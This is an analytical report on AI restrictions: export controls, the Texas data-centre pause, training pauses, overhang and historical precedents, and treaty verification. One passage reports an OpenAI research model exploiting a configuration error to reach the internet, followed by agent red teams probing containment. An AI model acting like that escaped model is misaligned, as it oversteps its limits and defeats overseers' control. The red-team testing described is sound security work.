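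The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers general capability and compares published models, so it misses any stronger model that a company has not published. The UK figure covers two models and one kind of task. Amodei was writing about companies, and he favours strict controls on chip sales.

A lag in months can also make a large difference in compute look small. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the example used earlier for growth in both inputs, then

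ratio of effective compute = 15^(lag in years)

A lag of four months corresponds to 2.5 times less effective compute, seven months to about 5 times less and a year to 15 times less. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good algorithms would be only ten months behind. Controls could therefore cut Chinese training compute severely and still leave only a small lag.

By the same formula, losing 40 percent of its compute would set a country back by a little over two months, not counting any slowdown in research. The effect is small because the loss happens only once. A control that lowered the growth rate of compute would matter more over time. If training compute grew fivefold a year in the US and threefold in China, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would increase by a factor of 4.6 in three years, adding nearly seven months to the gap.

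Without the controls, China might have closed the gap completely, or it might have stayed behind for other reasons, such as smaller budgets. Global Times, which has an incentive to present the Chinese industry favourably, quotes Xiang as saying that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. That cost would hold back Chinese companies even if the US sold them every chip they asked for, though the controls raise it.

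### Whether the controls caused China's response

Some people argue that the chip shortage caused by export controls forced Chinese developers to become more efficient and pushed China to build its own chip industry. Both effects remain in dispute. If both are real, the controls delay China temporarily but strengthen it over the long term.

#### The domestic chip industry

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out the two main positions. Nvidia's Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China creates an opportunity for Huawei and pushes China to develop its own products, while selling chips there would make it dependent on US technology. Anthropic's Amodei replies that China is determined to build a chip industry "one way or another" and that selling it chips only helps it during the years this will take. Both men's positions suit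 their companies, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The timing partly supports Amodei, because China's effort to replace foreign chips began well before the controls. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019.

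But the government's plans depended on companies buying domestic chips, and before 2022 Chinese internet companies mostly bought from Nvidia. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Even if those figures are inexact, domestic designers gained buyers they would otherwise have struggled to win. The controls thus gave Chinese manufacturers more production experience, which should lower their costs if Wright's law holds.

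The reopening of H200 sales could have tested the two positions. By Huang's reasoning, Chinese companies would return to Nvidia once they had permission, and work on domestic chips would become less urgent. Beijing held the chips at the border, so that did not happen. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

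Amodei can point to this as proof that China wants its own industry regardless of American policy. Huang can reply that four years of reversals taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. If Huang is right, the controls strengthened China's drive to build its own industry, and lifting them no longer reverses it. Ending other restrictions may also fail to restore the earlier market once buyers and governments have reorganised around them.

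A better test would compare growth in China's output of subsidised chips that the US restricts with growth in its output of subsidised chips that the US does not restrict. Faster growth in the restricted group would be evidence for Huang's view. The comparison would have to allow for the worldwide boom in demand for AI chips, which would have raised Chinese output even without controls.

#### Efficient algorithms

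DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow connections between chips are the clearest case of an export control causing an innovation. DeepSeek would have had less reason to develop them if it could have bought H100s. Its other methods are harder to attribute to the controls, since every developer wants to train more cheaply.

DeepSeek-V3's overall efficiency was also less exceptional than its reputation suggests. Training it took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion parameters used per token × 14.8 trillion training tokens), around a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, long enough for algorithms to become nearly seven times as efficient at the usual estimate of a threefold improvement a year. It was better than the original GPT-4, so its true efficiency gain was more than sixfold, but it may not have been far above the trend. Amodei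 made a similar argument in January 2025.

The controls could also have slowed Chinese algorithmic research. Developers with fewer chips run fewer experiments, which in growth models leads to fewer discoveries. DeepSeek might have found better methods with more chips. Its success shows that strong research is possible during a shortage, but not that the shortage caused that success.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing Chinese developers with companies of similar size in countries that the controls do not affect. If a European company with the same budget and unrestricted access to H100s adopted the same methods at about the same time, scarcity was probably not the cause. Researchers could also check whether Chinese developers became more efficient relative to others after October 2023, when the rules became much stricter. Either comparison would need information about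 experiments and staff that most companies keep secret.

### The Texas pause on data centres

Texas was the first large American test of a limit on data-centre building. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. At the power use of the H100 cluster described earlier, 75 megawatts is enough for about 60,000 H100s.

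A second pause followed on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that his order set no end date. He wanted to learn how data centres affect the grid, water supplies and household bills, not to slow AI.

The permit pause lasted eight weeks, until the regulator resumed its work on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, and the state's utility commission was due to discuss the reports on 17 December. Texas may restrict building again under its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium during her campaign, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas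 data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The pause affected fewer projects than the headlines implied, and counting everything in ERCOT's queue as delayed compute would exaggerate its effect several times over. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects totaling over 474 gigawatts, five times the Texas grid's record demand. Developers often apply in several places for a project they will build only once. When ERCOT sorted the applications in September, it excluded projects totaling 302 gigawatts from the first group to be studied and put only 66 gigawatts in the top tier.

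Developers could also avoid the grid. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* that the grid pause did not delay Chevron's planned gas plant in West Texas, which will supply Microsoft directly with 2.67 gigawatts from 2028. The first permit after the regulator resumed work apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. Work also continued on large campuses already under construction. In Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

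A pause on grid connections thus seems to delay some projects and push others to supply their own power, which is more expensive and not possible for every company. Kern reports about 38 gigawatts of announced gas capacity for such sites in Texas, but several of the largest projects have no customers yet. Other companies could build in another state. Researchers could estimate the net effect by comparing how much capacity opened in Texas and elsewhere before and after August. But large data centres take one to three years to build, so most of any shortfall would not appear until 2027 or later.

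### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted systems so that staff could find and repair the weaknesses. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but didn't announce it until three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

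Anthropic's pause is longer and narrower. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay will end in January at the earliest.

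Anthropic continued smaller-scale experiments in the meantime, which Amodei expects to make up for only part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If these staff moves last beyond January, they could slow its progress more than the delay itself.

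Anthropic has added a small restriction on its own research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety.

The post makes the same complaint about the pause, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its length is harder to confirm, and any estimate of its effect depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two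 models on 9 November, because it had already finished the training for them.

#### Progress lost in a few weeks

Even an outsider with full access would find the effects hard to detect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by about 8.5 percent in 11 days and 37 percent in six weeks. Release dates and test scores vary by more than that for other reasons.

A company can also recover some of the lost time through overhang on a very small scale. If Anthropic's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world's, it will be 11 percent larger after six weeks. A four-month training run could then take about 12 days less, recovering more than a quarter of the delay.

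The pauses also don't test how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms had been improving threefold a year, and it then held all its experiment compute constant for six weeks. The idea-production formula implies that algorithms would still have improved by about 12.7 percent during the freeze, even if ideas quickly get harder to find (β = 1), compared with 13.5 percent without it. No existing measure of algorithmic progress could detect that difference. The formula predicts a large loss only when a freeze lasts for years.

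### Chip orders during the restrictions

If restrictions made AI companies buy fewer chips, they could also reduce chip research. There is no sign that this happened in 2026. In July, Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans for the year, but this was before the Texas pause and the autumn training pauses, so their decisions show only how strong demand already was.

Nvidia's results are more informative, because its quarter to 25 October included most of the Texas pause and all of OpenAI's. The company had record data-centre sales of $107.6 billion and was still increasing its orders from suppliers. But these results mostly reflect decisions buyers made months earlier, and Nvidia's customers had more reason to keep their orders than to cancel, because cancelling could lose them their place in the queue.

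The November rule on rented chips may have a larger effect. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, or 10 to 14 percent of a year's sales at the latest quarterly rate. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

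If Kress is right, the rule will change who gets the chips without reducing the number that Nvidia sells. Export controls have restricted China without harming the chip industry largely because demand elsewhere was so strong. A worldwide restriction would leave no other AI buyers to take the chips, so the resilience of orders under export controls is weak evidence of how orders would respond to a worldwide restriction.

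Short pauses have the same limitation. A company that stops training for 11 days still expects to need every chip it has ordered, and it can use the chips it already has to serve customers and run experiments. Investors did not seem to expect much harm from Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although funds tracking a major share index also had to buy them that day.

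A pause of several years would change those expectations. Buyers would have to decide whether to renew contracts, owners whether to replace old chips, and manufacturers whether to start building new factories. Staff might leave for other fields. No one had to make these decisions during the pauses of 2026.

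## Evidence from other technologies: catch-up after a pause and controls on knowledge

Recent AI restrictions have been too short or too easy to evade to show what happens when a long restriction ends. Older technologies offer longer records, because wars, bans and treaties have held some of them back for years. The United States has also repeatedly tried to stop technical knowledge from spreading, as some restrictions on AI research would.

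### The overhang argument

Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for five years while chipmakers release better chips and researchers find better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers use all these improvements in one much larger run, and capability jumps towards the level it would have reached without the pause. Critics of a pause argue that this jump would give society and safety researchers less time to adjust than steady progress would.

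The argument assumes that chips keep improving even if AI developers buy fewer of them, that the restriction ends suddenly instead of loosening in stages, and that developers have the money and data centres for a far larger training run soon afterwards.

The size of the jump also depends on what the restriction covers. Under a cap on training compute, developers can still use better algorithms in the runs they are allowed, so most of the algorithmic gains appear during the restriction and only the gains from more compute are delayed until it ends. Scale-dependent innovations are an exception, since part of their gain appears only in larger runs. A ban on all training would delay the gains from both algorithms and compute.

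### Looking for precedents

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. He went through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 records of cost and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the rapid growth. He also considered bans that governments later lifted completely.

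The closest match was the land speed record. Cars got steadily faster until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947 or made much progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them after about 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend line, and another pause followed.

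Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but no outside event had held them back. The fourth generation required three simultaneous changes, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was an outside restriction that ended completely, but Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after it. Americans drank less after the ban than before, so consumption gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost, though it also depends on taxes and habits.

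Readers suggested the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the building of battleships, while aircraft and engines kept improving. After the treaties lapsed, the United States went from eight aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War to well over a hundred, most of them small. Heninger found possible catch-up growth in the total tonnage of the US navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in the navies of the other great powers. He then decided that the data were unreliable, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. The United States would also have built many ships to fight Japan even if it had never signed a treaty.

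Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon and offers several reasons. Temporary rules tend to last, and when governments do lift a ban, they often keep part of it. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not return when it ends. And if the restricted technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly.

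The claim about lasting rules is weaker than it sounds. Heninger cites a study of narrowly decided US state referendums in which only about 40 percent of the policies were still in force a century later. The Texas permit freeze and OpenAI's training pause also ended within weeks.

A more serious problem is that Heninger does not count how many technologies had a long, externally imposed pause and then failed to catch up. Most technologies in his sources probably never had such a pause. The hundreds of graphs without overhang may therefore mainly reflect how rare such pauses are, and provide little evidence about what happens after one.

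One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. On nuclear power, Heninger points out that advocates of lighter regulation hope for reactors ten times cheaper, a return to 1960s costs, rather than the millionfold fall the old trend would have produced by now. Another reader replied that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built, and that lifting the rules would bring some catch-up, but only after a slow period in which the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers.

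### When developers could catch up

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that catch-up after a restriction depends on two conditions. Developers must suddenly escape the restriction, because it ends or they find a way around it, and their progress must then return to where it would have been, not just resume at the old rate. If a restriction stays in force and nobody can evade it, the progress developers could make without it doesn't matter.

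A restriction could end suddenly if it expires on a fixed date, a rival's progress frightens governments into repealing it, or a court strikes it down. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of large training runs, instead of a cap that ends all at once.

He thinks catch-up falls somewhere between the two simple models but doesn't know where. Several feedback loops make a full recovery less likely. Better models bring in revenue, attract investment and researchers, and help with research, and a developer loses some of each benefit while it waits. Developers also learn from experience, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP will probably go better if the developer managed one of 10^27 the year before.

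#### Demand for chips during a pause

The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, extends this reasoning to every input. If large training runs were forbidden, companies would invest less in chip research, factories, algorithms and the software that supports training. Some of this work has to be done in sequence, so developers could not do it all at once when the pause ended. A sharp jump would be more plausible, according to the essay, if only one input had stopped improving.

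Commenters replied that a realistic pause would forbid only the largest training runs. Customers would still want existing models, so demand for chips would barely fall, and research on smaller models would continue. One guessed that such a pause would leave 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. Another expected chip research to continue for several years because of existing commitments.

The reply holds for a cap on training but not for a ban on AI services. It also depends on use continuing to grow quickly without better models. If growth in use slowed, chip orders could fall sharply even if every service stayed available.

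### How large the jump could be

Cheaper chips alone would produce a small jump. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a developer with the same budget and run length could afford four times as much compute after a five-year freeze. If the old trend of fivefold growth a year had continued, training compute would have grown about 3,000-fold (5^5). To catch up with that trend at once, the developer would have to spend about 780 times as much as on its last run before the freeze. If that run cost $100 million, the new one would cost $78 billion.

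The jump could be much larger if the world kept buying AI chips for other uses. The table assumes that a developer can use the same share of the world's AI chips for a training run as before the freeze, except in the first row, where the developer's budget stays the same.

| What happens during a five-year freeze | Compute available for the first new run | Years of the old growth recovered |
|---|---|---|
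| Budget unchanged, price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 4x | 0.9 |
| World stock of AI chips grows 1.5x a year | 8x | 1.3 |
| World stock grows 2.5x a year, as it does now | 98x | 2.8 |
| No freeze, training compute grows 5x a year | 3,125x | 5 |

Even in the third row, developers recover little more than half of the lost growth. But growth in training compute would probably have slowed without a freeze, since training runs cannot keep getting longer. At only 2.4-fold a year, training compute would have risen 80-fold in five years. In that case, a freeze that left chip sales untouched would let developers catch up completely in hardware. Continued chip purchases therefore matter more to overhang than improvements in the chips.

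Some estimates of catch-up after a pause are far too high. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a three-year pause would allow the equivalent of a 32,000-fold larger training run, by multiplying a 64-fold gain from three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards by 64 for algorithms and 8 for larger budgets. The hardware gain requires a new generation every year, but Nvidia's RTX 5090 came out more than two years after the 4090. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, algorithms improve threefold a year and budgets still grow eightfold, the result is about 500-fold. Uninterrupted progress of 15-fold a year would give about 3,400-fold over the same three years, so the commenter's estimate implies that developers would overshoot the trend almost tenfold after a pause.

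#### A model of partial catch-up

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose computing capacity keeps growing while it waits. Capacity doubles every six months. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The scenario covers the last stage before AI surpasses the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, the total time T in months satisfies

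2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + (2^(12/12) − 1)

The term in brackets is the research capacity that the developer forgoes during the pause. It is small compared with the developer's later capacity, so T is about 23 months, and a 12-month pause delays the result by only five months. If capacity had not grown during the pause, the delay would have been the full 12 months.

These numbers come from a scenario rather than data, and Gan assumes the growth in compute that the rest of the debate is about. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), applies the same assumption to two rival countries. At the start of a joint pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months because it would have more compute.

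Developers would also need data centres to house the chips, and very large ones take years to build. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts and take four to five years to build. If companies kept building data centres for other customers during the freeze, they could convert some of that space to training. Otherwise the recovery would also take years.

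#### Racing ahead to avoid overhang

Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, have drawn the opposite lesson, that developers should advance as fast as they can so that unused hardware does not build up. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a companion page to a book that opposes building superhuman AI, rejects this argument. It argues that if training a model takes more hardware than running it, the end of each training run frees enough chips to run a great many copies, so racing does not remove the overhang. The page adds that Altman then rushed to build much more computing hardware.

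### Attempts to control knowledge

A compute cap leaves researchers free to share whatever they discover. To slow algorithmic progress directly, a government might have to control ideas, code and publications. The United States has tried this with encryption, patented inventions and nuclear weapons.

#### Encryption

Until 1996 the US government treated most encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In practice the government readily approved only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on around 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

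The rules worked fairly well on large companies but badly on individuals. Netscape and Microsoft sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad for years, because they had products to license and a lot to lose. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code (the program in the form that people write and read) as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the book into computers.

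Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. The State Department had told him that his encryption program, Snuffle, was a munition, so he needed a licence to post it where foreigners could read it. The trial court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or prompt review by a judge.

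That ruling never became a lasting precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the panel ruled. The litigation added pressure, but the government also had commercial reasons to relax them. By then American companies were lobbying hard against the controls, and foreign firms sold hundreds of encryption products.

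Secrecy inside organisations lasted longer. Between 1970 and 1974, the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. American academics, unaware of the British work, discovered and published the same methods in 1976 and 1977. By 1974, IBM researchers had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which they kept secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Two Israeli academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. In these cases, secrecy delayed public knowledge by between a few years and about 16 years, until outsiders made the same discoveries.

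#### Secret inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would endanger national security. A secrecy order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who disobey can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years, while those who comply can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most of them on work that the government paid for or owns.

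Private inventors have resisted with some success. In 1978 the office imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on the inventors of a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders drew public protests, and the government lifted them within months.

The system probably works because it affects few inventors, many of whom work for the government anyway, and anyone can avoid it by not seeking a patent. It doesn't restrict people abroad who have the same idea. The system is therefore weak evidence that the government could keep a whole field of research secret.

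#### Nuclear weapons

Controls on nuclear knowledge go much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about nuclear weapon design secret unless the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the rule appears to cover even what a private citizen works out from public sources.

The controls slowed the spread of weapons less than their severity suggests. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies in the American programme. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, in large part because making enriched uranium or plutonium requires large, costly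 plants, and countries use treaties and inspectors to watch for them.

In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used unclassified documents and interviews. Judge Robert Warren banned publication because a specific law covered the information and the possible harm was grave. The ban lasted about six months. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

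### What these cases mean for research restrictions

US courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a rule or order that blocks speech before it is published. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that the munitions rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before publishing on encryption.

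Code has somewhat less free-speech protection than an article because it also does something when a computer runs it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films. The court reasoned that the order restricted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could make the same argument about an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether weights are speech or whether scientists have a constitutional right to do research.

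The likely difficulty in court therefore depends on what a restriction forbids:

| Rule | Nearest US precedent | Likely difficulty in court |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Safety rules for industrial equipment | Low |
| Conditions on federal research grants | Guidelines for DNA experiments | Low |
| Ban on sending code or weights abroad | Encryption export rules | Uncertain |
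| Ban on private experiments in a named field | None that is close | Uncertain |
| Ban on publishing methods | *The Progressive* and the Pentagon Papers | High |

These are rough readings of older cases, and a judge who saw evidence of catastrophic danger might allow much more restriction. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, which shows how much weight it can give to national security. A law with narrow definitions, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would avoid several of the faults the appeals court found in Bernstein's case.

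A restriction on research is more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulates how computers are used rather than which ideas are studied. A rule that no laboratory may run experiments above a certain size looks like a rule about conduct. A rule against looking for more efficient training methods, at any scale, singles out a subject of research, and researchers could break it just by working on paper. A treaty would not remove this problem, because it cannot override the Constitution.

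The government has more control over research by its employees and grant recipients. It can classify research that it owns or controls. It can also require employees to submit their writing for review, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld for a former CIA officer in 1980. It can attach conditions to grants, which is how the DNA guidelines bind American researchers. But most leading AI research happens in private companies that do not need federal grants. The First Amendment does not stop those companies from keeping their own methods secret.

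### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

The land speed record supports the idea that inputs keep improving during a pause, but record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines. AI buyers account for a smaller share of demand for leading-edge logic than for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which depend heavily on them. However, few people were willing to pay for a faster car, whereas AI developers have far more money and would not leave a better chip unused for several years once the law allowed them to buy it.

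The naval case is closer to AI in that the technology mattered to rival powers. Countries rearmed when they expected a war and could spend almost without limit. If governments ended an AI restriction because they feared a rival, they might likewise pay for data centres that a private company could not afford. Recovery would probably be much slower if the restriction simply expired after investors had put their money elsewhere.

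Published algorithms and model weights resemble encryption software in that people can copy them perfectly and send them abroad in minutes. But the encryption program PGP worked at full strength on a home computer, while a method for training large models is of limited use to somebody without thousands of chips. A stolen or published model is closer to PGP than a training method is, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

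Controls on nuclear materials such as uranium support weaker controls on knowledge of how to build weapons, and controls on compute could do the same for AI. But chips have millions of legitimate users, and the compute needed for a given AI capability falls severalfold each year. The amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. Combined restrictions on compute and knowledge would therefore become less effective unless governments lowered the compute limit as algorithms improved.

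Secrecy inside companies may delay the spread of AI methods more than any law against publishing them. The British and IBM cases suggest that a secret can last for years when few people work on the problem. Many more researchers work on AI, in several countries, and they often change employers, so AI secrets will probably leak or be rediscovered sooner. Even a one-year delay would matter to a developer without the method, although the company that found it could keep using it.

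## What proposed restrictions would target, and how long they would hold

Several groups have drafted plans that would let governments halt or slow AI development. The plans combine limits on training, data centres, chip production and research in different ways. Developers could keep improving any input that a plan does not restrict.

### What each design would stop

| Target | What would stop | What could continue | What would weaken it |
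|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Growth of the biggest models | Chip sales, AI services, small experiments, better algorithms | Falling compute requirements |
| Data centres | Secret large training runs | Whatever inspectors permit | Hidden chips, training spread over many small sites |
| Chip production | Growth in the world's compute | Use of existing chips, better algorithms | Falling compute requirements |
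| Research | Part of algorithmic progress | Use of existing models and methods | Secret or unrecognised research |

Monitoring data centres does little by itself, but a limit on training requires it, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how large a company's training runs are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few suppliers make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

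*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chips themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or work only with a licence its owner must renew. This would reduce the need for inspectors, but nobody has yet built such a chip that could resist tampering by a determined government.

#### A moratorium on chip production

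A government could also stop the supply of new AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that this would be much easier to verify than a limit on training. Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a chip factory had closed, without finding out what anyone's chips were computing.

That advantage applies mainly to complete closures. Barnett and colleagues think governments could verifiably close factories with existing technology, but that inspections to check which chips a working factory makes would need significant development. Closing factories would also end production of the phone and PC processors they make. Governments could spare most of those processors by stopping production of only high-bandwidth memory and very large AI packages, which have few other buyers, but inspectors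 would then have to monitor working factories.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without restrictions on algorithmic research. They reason that the world may not yet have built enough chips to train a dangerous system, and cite forecasts that AI compute will grow a hundredfold by 2030. But if such a system needed 100 times the compute available when production stopped, algorithms that improved threefold a year would close that gap in 4.2 years. For the delay to last 20 years, algorithms could improve no more than 1.26-fold a year. The claim depends on algorithmic progress slowing sharply once compute stops growing. Existing chips would also wear out, which would lengthen the delay but gradually take away the AI services people already use.

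### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed plan. It is a draft treaty with 15 articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades. The drafters acknowledge that neither government currently wants such a treaty, and they call their numbers guesses.

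#### Limits on training

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The main limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies could keep running the models they already have but could not train another with as much compute as V3. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and a low limit leaves room for some algorithmic progress. They would rather limit what a model can do, but developers cannot reliably predict that before training it.

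The separate limit on further training covers existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall published weights, but they could try to stop anyone from substantially improving the models. The coalition could exempt larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

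#### Chips and data centres

Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Some smaller clusters would have to move, though their owners could still use them remotely.

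The cluster limit is consistent with the training limits. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do plenty of legal training, but using one to break the main rule would be impractical.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, but are unsure whether the agencies could locate those with 1,000 and expect them to struggle with those below 100. To find small clusters, governments would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting, police investigations and informants.

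Factories could continue to make AI chips, and inspectors would track each chip from production to installation. The United States and China could agree to limit annual output to replacements and modest growth. That would reduce overhang, because a country that left the agreement would have fewer spare chips for catching up.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. They could watch through cameras, measure power use or repeat a sample of the declared work. A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does, so slow connections would hinder training while affecting that other work much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could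 not determine.

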